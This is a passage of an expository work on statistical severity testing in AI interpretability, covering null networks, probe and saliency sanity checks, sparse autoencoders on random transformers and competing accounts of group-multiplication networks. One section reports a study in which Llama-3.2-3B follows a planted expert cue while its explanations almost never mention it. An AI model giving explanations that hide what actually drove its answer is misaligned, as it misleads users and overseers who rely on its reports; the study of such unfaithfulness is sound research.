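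Van Dongen and colleagues also think that Mayo's measure neglects context. In the water-plant example, a sample mean of 152 degrees supports the claim that the true mean is above 153 with a severity of only 0.16. The severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150, although an engineer would then have good reason to take emergency measures. Mayo replies that a reading 50 standard errors above normal would first make her suspect the thermometer. Her more important reply is that 152 can be far from 100 without being evidence for a mean above 153. I think she is right about the evidence. The engineer's urgency is still reasonable, but that is because 152 degrees is already bad and waiting could be harmful.

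Mayo's main reply is that how a claim was selected affects how severely the data test it. Suppose a clinical trial finds no benefit from a drug, and the researchers then search the data for any subgroup of patients who did better on it. The Bayes factor for the subgroup they find is the same as if they had named it in advance. Mayo wants to know how often such a search would find an impressive subgroup if the drug did nothing. A Bayesian could give the subgroup claim a low prior, but Mayo thinks the problem is the search, not how believable the claim is.

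She makes a similar point about optional stopping, where a researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks good. She writes that such a researcher can always get strong Bayes-factor evidence against a true null hypothesis. That is correct if the alternative is whatever value best fits the data, but too strong if the alternative, including any priors within it, was fixed beforehand. If a point null hypothesis is true, the average Bayes factor in favour of a fixed alternative is 1, so it reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. This limit holds even if the researcher checks after every observation.

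The limit gives much less protection to someone who tries many hypotheses. With 20 unrelated subgroups and a threshold of 10, each could have up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

Mayo's other complaint is that a Bayes factor may compare two hypotheses that are both wrong. Van Dongen and colleagues discussed a single white swan as evidence for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black". The swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is infinite. But a sample in which 30% of the swans were white would also give an infinite Bayes factor for the 90% hypothesis, even though that hypothesis describes the sample very badly. Similarly, a circuit can look good because it outperforms random sets of heads, if no one has compared it with a serious rival.

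Van Dongen and colleagues propose that there is evidence for a claim only if the Bayes factor is high enough and the design had a low probability of producing misleading evidence. Mayo points out that the second condition contradicts the likelihood principle, because it makes the strength of the result depend on data that never occurred. This criticism doesn't undermine their advice to test specific hypotheses, which suits claims about internals well. A predicted range for the effect of an ablation is easier to refute than a prediction that the ablation will have some effect.

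A Bayesian who accepts the likelihood principle also has to ask how the data were selected. In the earlier example of 20 sets of temperature readings, a Bayesian who has all 20 can analyse them together. One who receives only the hottest needs to know how it was chosen, because that changes the likelihood. If the true mean is 150, the hottest of 20 sets is far more likely than a single set to reach 152.

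### Whether severity improves with more data

Glymour objects that severity does not converge as the sample grows. More data should eventually settle a statistical question, and the power of an ordinary test against any fixed alternative approaches 1. But he argues that severity varies as much with a million observations as with ten, so a fixed standard for what counts as severe never becomes more reliable.

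His argument is short. The severity of the claim that the true mean μ is above μ₁ is:

SEV(μ > μ₁) = F₁(x̄)

F₁ gives the probability of a sample mean at or below any value when the true mean is μ₁. If the true mean really is μ₁, the observed mean x̄ is a random draw from the distribution F₁ describes, so it has a 30% chance of falling in the lowest 30%, a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 95%, and so on. Severity is therefore equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the sample size. If researchers accept claims with a severity above 0.95, this claim will pass 5% of the time however much data they collect.

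Power is calculated with a fixed cut-off. As the sample grows, the distribution of the test statistic under a given alternative moves further above that cut-off, until the test almost always rejects the null hypothesis. Severity instead uses the observed result as its cut-off, which moves with the distribution.

The argument is valid, but it covers only the claim whose threshold is exactly the true value. To see what happens elsewhere, call the true mean μ\* and write the sample mean as μ\* + Zσ/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable. Substituting this into the severity formula gives:

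SEV(μ > μ₁) = Φ(Z + √n(μ\* − μ₁)/σ)

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below the value in brackets. If μ₁ equals μ\*, the second term vanishes and Glymour's result follows. If μ₁ is below μ\*, the claim is true, the second term grows without limit, and severity tends to 1. If μ₁ is above μ\*, the claim is false and severity tends to 0.

For the water plant, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees and a true mean of 152, the chances of a severity above 0.95 are as follows:

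| Claim about the true mean | 100 readings | 400 readings | 1,600 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 151 (true) | 26% | 64% | 99% |
| Above 152 (just false) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Above 153 (false) | 0.4% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |

The middle row shows the case Glymour describes. When the mean is exactly 152, the claim "above 152" is false but still passes 5% of the time, the rate the researchers accepted when they chose 0.95 as their standard. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level likewise rejects a true point null hypothesis 5% of the time, however large the sample. Mayo notes that p-values are correspondingly uniformly distributed when the null hypothesis is true.

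Only the objection to fixed thresholds remains. To make the error rate at the boundary disappear, researchers must raise the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows. Glymour shows that this works for any given alternative, but no single schedule for raising the threshold works equally well for all of them, because values close together take more data to tell apart. This difficulty is minor for most claims about internals. Wang and colleagues could generate 100,000 sentences from their templates, and with that many prompts, random noise is rarely the main reason to doubt a claim.

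### Claims whose falsity implies no probabilities

A harder problem is that many claims about internals lack a formula like the one for the water plant, which gave definite probabilities for the sample at each possible mean temperature. If head 9.6 is not a name mover, it could be doing any number of other things, so we can't infer how probable a given patching result would be. Severity therefore seems to have no defined value for such claims, and demanding severe tests of them seems empty.

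Mayo answers that severity does not require a number. In her 1997 paper she writes that some of the strongest arguments of this kind rest on "entirely qualitative assessments of severity". These assessments depend on how extraordinary the circumstances would have to be for an error to escape several well-understood ways of detecting it. In the example of the three scales that all registered the weight of a book, nobody needs a probability model of faulty scales to see that the argument is good.

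Because she tests claims piecemeal, she also holds that "H is false" means, in a particular experiment, that a particular error is present, so it doesn't have to cover every alternative to H. If H is the claim that a factor causes at least a certain share of an effect, "H is false" means that the factor causes less. A doctor can test whether a sore throat is due to strep without listing every other possible cause or assigning each a probability.

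Researchers can learn how to detect an error by producing it on purpose. After an antibiotic capsule stuck in her throat, Mayo watched another one dissolve in a glass of water and worked out how the first had probably caused an ulcer. She also suggests magnifying small errors, for example by driving a long, known distance to reveal a slight fault in an odometer.

The claim "Head 9.6 copies names" can be broken up in the same way. One possible error is that almost any head would score high on the copying test. Wang and colleagues had evidence against this, since their name movers scored far higher than the average head. Researchers can also use the other heads' scores to estimate roughly how likely a high score is in general. A second possible error is that the effect of patching the head depends on the replacement activations, so researchers can try several kinds. A third is that the head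 copies names only in the 15 templates, so researchers need to test it on sentences that don't follow them. These checks can't rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of.

Bayesians have much the same difficulty. To calculate how strongly a result supports a claim over its denial, they need the probability of the result if the claim is false, and the denial of a broad claim again includes every unknown alternative. Mayo cites the philosopher Wesley Salmon's remark that supplying this number would seem to require predicting the future course of science. A Bayes factor avoids the problem by comparing the claim with one specific alternative, but this leaves the others untested.

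The objection still has some force. The judgement that a claim "would probably have failed" the test if it were false can be wishful, and two experts may disagree about it as much as they would about a prior. A pass rate measured on one kind of false case may also be a poor guide to other kinds. But this judgement is easier to check for neural networks than in most sciences, because researchers can often build or alter a network so that the claim is false, run the same procedure on it, and count how often the claim passes.

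### What both camps would have researchers report

Mayo recommends that users of Bayes factors add a report of how severely each claim has passed, "even if only qualitative". Van Dongen and colleagues are unlikely to accept her reason for it, but they want researchers to choose specific, contrasting hypotheses and work out the chance of misleading evidence before collecting data. Both approaches require a researcher to say in advance what result would count against the claim. Both also require an account of how the claim was found. Mayo needs it to assess the error probabilities, and a Bayesian needs it to write down the right likelihood when only selected results are available. For a claim about a circuit, researchers would report how many candidate circuits, prompts and measures of success they tried, and which ablation or patching results would have led them to give up the claim.

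## False passes: running the method where the claim is false

Researchers can estimate how often a test passes when the claim is false by running the same analysis on networks that lack the claimed mechanism. These are called null networks, and the share that pass is the test's false-pass rate. Researchers can also run a scrambled version of the analysis, such as a probe trained on random labels.

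Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, applied Mayo's idea of severe tests to the claim that image-recognition networks see the way people do. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, describes an experiment of the kind they recommend. People and networks learn to sort objects into categories that depend on how the parts are arranged, such as which part is on top. Their answers agree until the experimenter swaps the positions of the parts. People then change their answers but the networks don't, apparently because they were using only the parts. The earlier agreement was poor evidence of a shared mechanism, since a network that ignored the arrangement would have agreed with people just as well.

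In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues apply severe testing to claims about internals. They want researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent when it is. They say a hypothesis should at least predict something different from what an untrained model would show. They also suggest trying the methods on systems whose design is already known.

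### How many null networks are enough

Suppose a researcher runs an analysis on 10 null networks and none of them passes. This sounds reassuring, but 10 is a small sample. If the false-pass rate is q and the null networks are independent, the chance that none of n passes is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 10, the bound is 26%. A test that passes a quarter of all false claims would still show no false passes in 10 trials about one time in 20.

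| Null networks run, none passing | 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

If one null network passes, the researcher needs 93 in total, instead of 59, to keep the bound under 5%. The false-pass rate affects how strongly a pass supports a claim. If a test detects 90% of true claims and passes 5% of false ones, a pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 18. If the test passes 26% of false claims, a pass multiplies those odds by only about 3.5.

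*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a related calculation that needs fewer null networks. The researcher scores the real network and B null networks, counts how many nulls score at least as high as the real one, and computes:

p = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

If all 20 nulls score lower than the real network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is a valid test of whether the real network stands out, because a network no different from the nulls would have only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring highest. But it does not show that a pass mark set at the real network's score has a false-pass rate below 5%. With no passes among 20 nulls, the upper bound on that rate is 14%. A developer who wants to reuse one fixed pass mark on many models needs the 14% bound.

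The null networks also have to go through the whole analysis. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives that generative AI produces in science, warns that a control underestimates the false-pass rate if it leaves out the researcher's rules for selecting the result. If a researcher tries all 12 layers of a model and reports the best one, the right comparison is the best layer of each null network.

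*Phantom Evidence* also argues for running the null when a test has many possible answers, because the method may do better there than guessing would. Suppose a method picks the right answer out of 100 with 90% accuracy. If it succeeds only 1% of the time on the null, as guessing would, then success is 90 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, which makes it very strong evidence. But if something in the wrong answers gives them away, the method may succeed 10% of the time on the null, and the ratio drops to 9.

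### Saliency maps and probes

The best-known early use of null networks was to test saliency maps, which colour an image's pixels by how much each supposedly mattered to a network's classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned no real relationship between images and labels.

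Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so those methods passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, but it could still give a wrong account of the classification.

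The result for a third method, integrated gradients, depended on how the maps were compared. After several rounds of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their importance stayed similar. But when the ranking also included whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same fall after randomising only the last layer, and adds that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised.

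In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and randomised the property being probed. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. These tags have no linguistic structure, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with each word.

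| Probe for part of speech | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear probe was nearly as accurate on random ones, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of that size did slightly better on the random version than on the real one (93.0% against 92.3%).

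The control also changed a conclusion about where ELMo represents parts of speech. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%). But the gap in accuracy between real and random tags was larger on the second layer, at 31.4 points compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead may come from how easily a probe can identify individual words there.

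Later work questioned whether random tags make a good null. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table, with nothing to learn, solves the control task for every word it has seen. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. That accuracy dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on how clearly the activations distinguish one word from another. A low score on random tags can therefore mean that the probe is too simple to memorise or that the activations make memorising hard.

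### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on three kinds of null network. The first was the model before any training. The other two had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, but one of these kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input.

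Heap and colleagues then scored the SAEs' features with a standard automated procedure. They prompted a language model to describe a feature from texts that activate it, then to use that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were the ones that activate the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores came close to chance only in a further control, where they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that a repeated word got a different vector each time.

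The noise control suggests why random networks did so well. A random network gives each word a consistent vector, then passes it through layers that mix the numbers but keep the word identifiable. An SAE can then find a feature that activates on a single word, and a description such as "the word 'serendipitous'" will be accurate. Heap and colleagues add that language is already sparse, meaning that any one concept is rare. They show in toy models that random layers can preserve or even increase this sparsity, but leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

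Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low, and features kept responding to one or a few tokens. So the finding is about the automated scores and doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. The scores also distinguish the networks in some cases. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and earlier work on a one-layer transformer had also found a clear gap.

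In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network, mainly Google's Gemma-2-2B, but fixed parts of each SAE at, or close to, their random starting values. In their headline results, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on finding concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts.

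These near-ties are less damaging than they look. The restricted SAE that came closest overall only had to keep each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher, where 1 means the two point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. A direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this SAE could still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, one type of SAE accounted for 58% of the variance in the activations instead of 85%, and another scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing instead of about 0.73. The single-feature probing result is more worrying, because the SAE with fully frozen directions could match the ordinary one at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate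 with almost any concept.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. It found places in the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model from 2018, with all its weights randomised. On 300 sentences from film reviews, dozens of components of the random activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests, which would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, and the paper distinguishes four ways in which an analysis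 like this can go wrong:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the random seed, the sample or the settings, or the analyst has not corrected for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** for example, a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

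Null networks are most useful against the last of these. They help little with non-identifiability, because several rival explanations of the real network can all pass a test that a null network fails.

The paper then compares each of three ordinary probing results with 100 null networks. Sentiment probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, although the later layers were starting to do better. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third result was that a probe can predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, which had been used to claim that language models represent geography. The paper tested this on Pythia-160M, randomising everything except the embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe accounted for about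 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead of the null.

The geography result is the most informative of the three. A comparison with guessing would have attributed to the layers information that was already in the embeddings. Comparison with the null separates the layers' contribution from that of the embeddings, and the layers' contribution is smaller but real. The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows only that this probe, on sentences averaged into single vectors, detected nothing that training had added, and a better probe might detect something.

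### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) shows how two reasonable nulls can lead to opposite conclusions. The study tested whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 percentage points, but the model's explanations mentioned the cue less than 1% of the time. The explanations might still depend on the cue without mentioning it.

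Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that captured which option the cue had named, with an R² of 0.95 on new questions. He then erased the relevant direction while the model was about to explain itself and measured how far its next-word probabilities moved towards what they would have been with a different cue. He repeated the intervention with two kinds of null direction. One was drawn at random to match the overall spread of the model's activations. The other was fitted the same way as the real directions, but after he had scrambled the labels for which option each cue named.

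The fitted direction had a larger effect than the geometry-matched random one in all three repetitions. A researcher who stopped there could have reported that the explanation uses the cue. But the scrambled-label direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the fitted direction's effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to accept the claim only if this share was below 50%, with its whole 95% confidence interval also below 50%, so the claim failed.

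Scrambling the labels is a stricter control than using a random direction because it removes the concept but keeps most of the procedure. The scrambled direction still comes from the activations of real prompts with different cues, so it may pick up whatever else tends to vary among them. However, scrambling also changed which pairs of options the procedure compared. The scrambled direction was also still a mixture of real differences between cues, so it could have kept some information about the cue, which would make the null too strict. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the original effect was only 0.28% as large as the effect of actually changing the cue.

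The real and null interventions also have to match in size. In a fourth and smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, one version of the test met the standard. It replaced the cue information instead of erasing it, and neither null reproduced the effect. But the edits along the fitted direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled-label direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass but does not treat it as clean evidence that the model uses the cue.

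He found the same problem in activation patching. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the output by 0.194 when the activations came from a run with the original cue, and by 0.189 when they came from a run with a different cue. Almost any activations from the answering stage would have moved the output, whatever the cue.

### Whether random networks are a fair comparison

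A fully random network is often too weak a control. With random weights, GPT-2 small would have no preference for "Mary" over "John", so a search for the IOI circuit would have nothing to trace. This test would show that the search does not report a circuit when there is no behavior to explain, but not that it avoids naming the wrong heads in a model that does the task another way. Testing that requires a null network that performs the task without the claimed mechanism, which a researcher may have to build. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise describes ruling out random computation as a low bar.

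Random networks can also be too strict a baseline, because they have structure of their own. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE that finds a feature for a single word in a random network may be describing that network correctly. In that case, it seems unfair to call the high score a false pass.

Whether random BERT is a null network depends on the claim. It is one for the claim "Training taught BERT to represent sentiment", which is false of random BERT, so a test that random BERT passes is poor evidence for that claim. But a probe can decode sentiment from random BERT's activations, so random BERT is not a null network for the claim "A probe can decode sentiment from these activations". Most of the disagreement about random networks goes away once researchers say which claim they are testing. Papers that report decodability are usually meant to suggest something about what the network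 has learned, and the random network is the right comparison for that purpose.

There is also more than one way to randomise a network. Heap and colleagues found that random networks whose weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training. They suspect that the overall scale of the weights matters. A researcher who used only the untrained model for comparison would have used a weaker null without realising it.

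A stricter null can eliminate a large share of the positive results that survived a weaker one. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports tests of 141 hypotheses about networks trained on biological data. About 40 gave results in the predicted direction, roughly 27 of those survived a first null, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one.

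### Which error each null can expose

| Null | What it keeps | Error it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full randomisation | The architecture and the input text | The method succeeds without any learning | Wrong accounts of a network that can do the task |
| Partial reinitialisation | All weights outside the chosen layers | The researcher credits a layer with information from elsewhere | Errors that originate in the layers left intact |
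| Earlier checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | The researcher mistakes a general skill for the mechanism of a later one | Little, if the mechanism was truly absent, but this is hard to confirm |
| Scrambled labels | The trained network and the fitting procedure | The procedure produces the effect without the concept | Whether the network's training produced the structure |

Partial reinitialisation suits claims about where a network does something. In the geography probe, for example, the researchers kept the embeddings and randomised the rest, so they could measure what the later layers added. But the intact layers may then receive inputs unlike any in training, so a change in the result could come from general disruption.

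Earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, are the most realistic null here. Suppose that at one checkpoint a language model can write grammatical sentences but still chooses between "Mary" and "John" at chance. If the analysis identifies the same heads as name movers at that checkpoint, it is probably detecting a general tendency to copy words and not the mechanism behind IOI. But a network can develop parts of a mechanism before its behaviour changes, so a pass at an early checkpoint may be correct. Counting it as false would make the test look worse than it is.

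Scrambling the labels takes little compute, since the researcher can reuse stored activations, and it suits any claim that rests on a fitted probe or direction. It can't test a claim about what training did, because the network itself stays the same. A researcher testing that kind of claim would have to train a new network on scrambled labels each time, as Adebayo and colleagues did.

A false-pass rate measured on one of these nulls does not apply to the others. If 59 networks with random weights all fail a test, the researcher can be fairly confident that random networks rarely pass it. But the problem with the direction fitted to Llama's activations showed up only because someone scrambled the labels. A report of a false-pass rate should name the null, explain why the claim is false there, and state how many null networks were tested and how many passed.

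## Rival explanations that pass the same tests

A claim can pass on the real network, fail on every null network and still be wrong, because a different mechanism would have passed as well. This happened with networks small enough for researchers to examine every weight. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that these networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that it sorts permutations into classes called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed, which they reported in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

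### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation is a rearrangement. If four cards are in the order 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing that row gives 4 1 2 3. Together, the two steps equal one permutation, which moves the last card to the front. Mathematicians call combining permutations this way multiplication. The order of the steps matters, since reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1.

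Five cards have 120 permutations, which together form a group called S5. All three teams trained networks to take two of these permutations, x and y, and pick out their product from the 120 candidates. That makes 14,400 possible questions. The networks have one layer of neurons between input and output, 128 of them in the main network of Chughtai and colleagues. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, an operation called ReLU. The result then raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer z:

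score(z) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) × ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Here lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ are lists of 120 numbers learned for neuron i in training, and b(z) is a fixed adjustment for each answer. A trained network gets almost every question right. The dispute is about what pattern these numbers follow.

Chughtai and colleagues found the pattern in representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. Rotations are the simplest example. A turn by an angle θ has the matrix

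| | |
|---|---|
| cos θ | −sin θ |
| sin θ | cos θ |

Multiplying the rotation matrix for 90° by the one for 180° gives the matrix for 270°. The trace of a rotation matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, equals 2 cos θ for a rotation by θ, so it is largest when θ is 0°. A network could therefore multiply the two input matrices, apply the inverse of each candidate rotation to the product, and choose the candidate that gives the largest trace. For inputs of 90° and 180°, the candidate 270° scores 2, 0° and 180° score 0, and 90° scores −2.

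The same method works for permutations. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered from 1 to 4, each permutation of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners in the same way, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes that movement. For five cards, the counterpart is a four-dimensional solid with five corners, and the matrices are 4 × 4. Another representation uses a single number, +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues seemed to use the 4 × 4 and single-number representations.

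Sorting the 24 permutations of four cards by where they put card 1 gives four classes of six. The six permutations that leave card 1 in first place form a subgroup, because doing any two of them in succession gives another of the six. The four classes are the subgroup's cosets. We could also sort the permutations by the starting place of the card that ends up last.

With both ways of sorting, we can work out simple facts about a product, such as whether card 1 ends up last. The first permutation moves card 1 to some place, and the second fills the last place from some place. Card 1 ends up last only if these two places are the same. In the example above, the swap moves card 1 to place 3, but the reversal fills the last place from place 1, so card 1 does not end up last.

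A neuron can make this comparison by adding two numbers that sum to zero exactly when the places match. In an example from Stander and colleagues, one input contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the coset, and the other contributes the same values with the signs reversed. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs flipped. If either neuron is active, card 1 is not last, and the network raises the score of every answer that puts card 1 elsewhere. With five cards there are 25 combinations of card and place to check, and only the correct answer receives every increase.

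### Four lines of evidence for matrix multiplication

Chughtai and colleagues supported their account with four kinds of evidence, and Stander and colleagues reconsidered each. Two of the four fit the coset account equally well.

If the network compares traces, its output scores should be a sum of traces from the representations it uses. The scores correlated at 0.77 with the traces of the 4 × 4 matrices and at 0.51 with the even-odd number. Together, these two patterns accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores. That looks like a risky prediction that came true, since the scores could have varied in many other ways.

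But the trace of one of these 4 × 4 matrices is the number of cards the permutation leaves in place, minus one. So ranking candidates by trace is the same as ranking them by how many cards they put where the correct answer puts them. A network that uses cosets to check which cards are in which places would in effect count the same thing. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link.

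The other kind of evidence the two accounts share comes from ablations. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the activations that corresponded to the 4 × 4 product matrix, the main network's loss (the error that training minimises) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing what their account treated as noise did no harm and often helped. Stander and colleagues did not repeat all these ablations, but they found that the neurons with a coset pattern were essential. When they removed every neuron without such a pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of their 128 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. Both accounts identify much the same parts of the network as important.

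Stander and colleagues could not replicate the remaining evidence, which concerned what the network stores and computes. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that the input and output weights act as lookup tables for the matrices, because the two representations accounted for nearly all the variance of the input weights and 94% for the output weights. They had also concluded that the neurons multiply the matrices, because the product matrix could be recovered almost exactly from the activations. Stander and colleagues found weights concentrated on a few representations but attributed this to cosets. They found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the even-odd number.

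The recovered product matrices are weaker evidence than they seem. Chughtai and colleagues obtained them by isolating the part of the activations that corresponds to the product and then changing its coordinates. Like a successful probe, this shows that a researcher can extract the matrix, but not how the network arrived at its answer. The product accounted for only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, while the two separate inputs accounted for 77%.

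Stander and colleagues also had evidence that the matrix account does not predict. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so they could check every neuron against all of them. Across 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six items, more than 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most hardly varied within a coset at all. Picking the best of 156 subgroups could produce a weak pattern by chance, but not one this sharp.

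### Interventions that a different mechanism also passes

Stander and colleagues concluded that several theories can fit the same observations. They therefore changed the networks in ways for which the coset account predicted a result, and all the predictions came true. They wrote that only these experiments made them confident in that account.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, as on a clock with 53 hours. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and zero by itself. Neither has useful cosets, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

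| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on the 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

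The effects differ in size, partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time, but they are in the same direction. The coset account predicted only the direction, so the clock networks pass the same test.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value in the S5 networks left accuracy perfect and lowered the loss. This result had seemed especially telling, and Stander and colleagues called it a very strange property that the matrix account does not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets. For any sum s, ReLU(s) = (s + |s|)/2. If the s/2 terms cancel out across neurons, only |s|/2 affects the scores, so switching to the absolute value doubles the scores. A network that already answers correctly then becomes more confident, and its loss falls.

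These experiments had some value, since the coset account would have been in doubt if reversing the sign of one input had made no difference. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can give strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. In Mayo's terms, the results agreed with the coset account, but they probably would have done so even if it were false.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

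Wu and colleagues propose an account that explains what both earlier teams saw. If we again picture permutations as movements of a solid's corners, a neuron's input number on their account depends on how far along a fixed direction the permutation's matrix sends one corner. So all permutations that send the corner to the same place give the same number, which produces the coset pattern. The number also comes from the entries of a single representation's matrix, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues found.

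Neither team had described how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues found at least one neuron for every pair of corners, all using the same direction. This arrangement makes the output depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer. It also explains why networks in the 2023 paper learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. The more common one can work with 5 corners and 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 corners and 100 neurons.

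To test their account, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced. A compact proof turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. The program works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest lead that the correct answer can have over the others in the idealised network.
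3. It calculates an upper limit on how much of that lead the real network could lose by differing from the idealised one.
4. It counts the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must answer these correctly.

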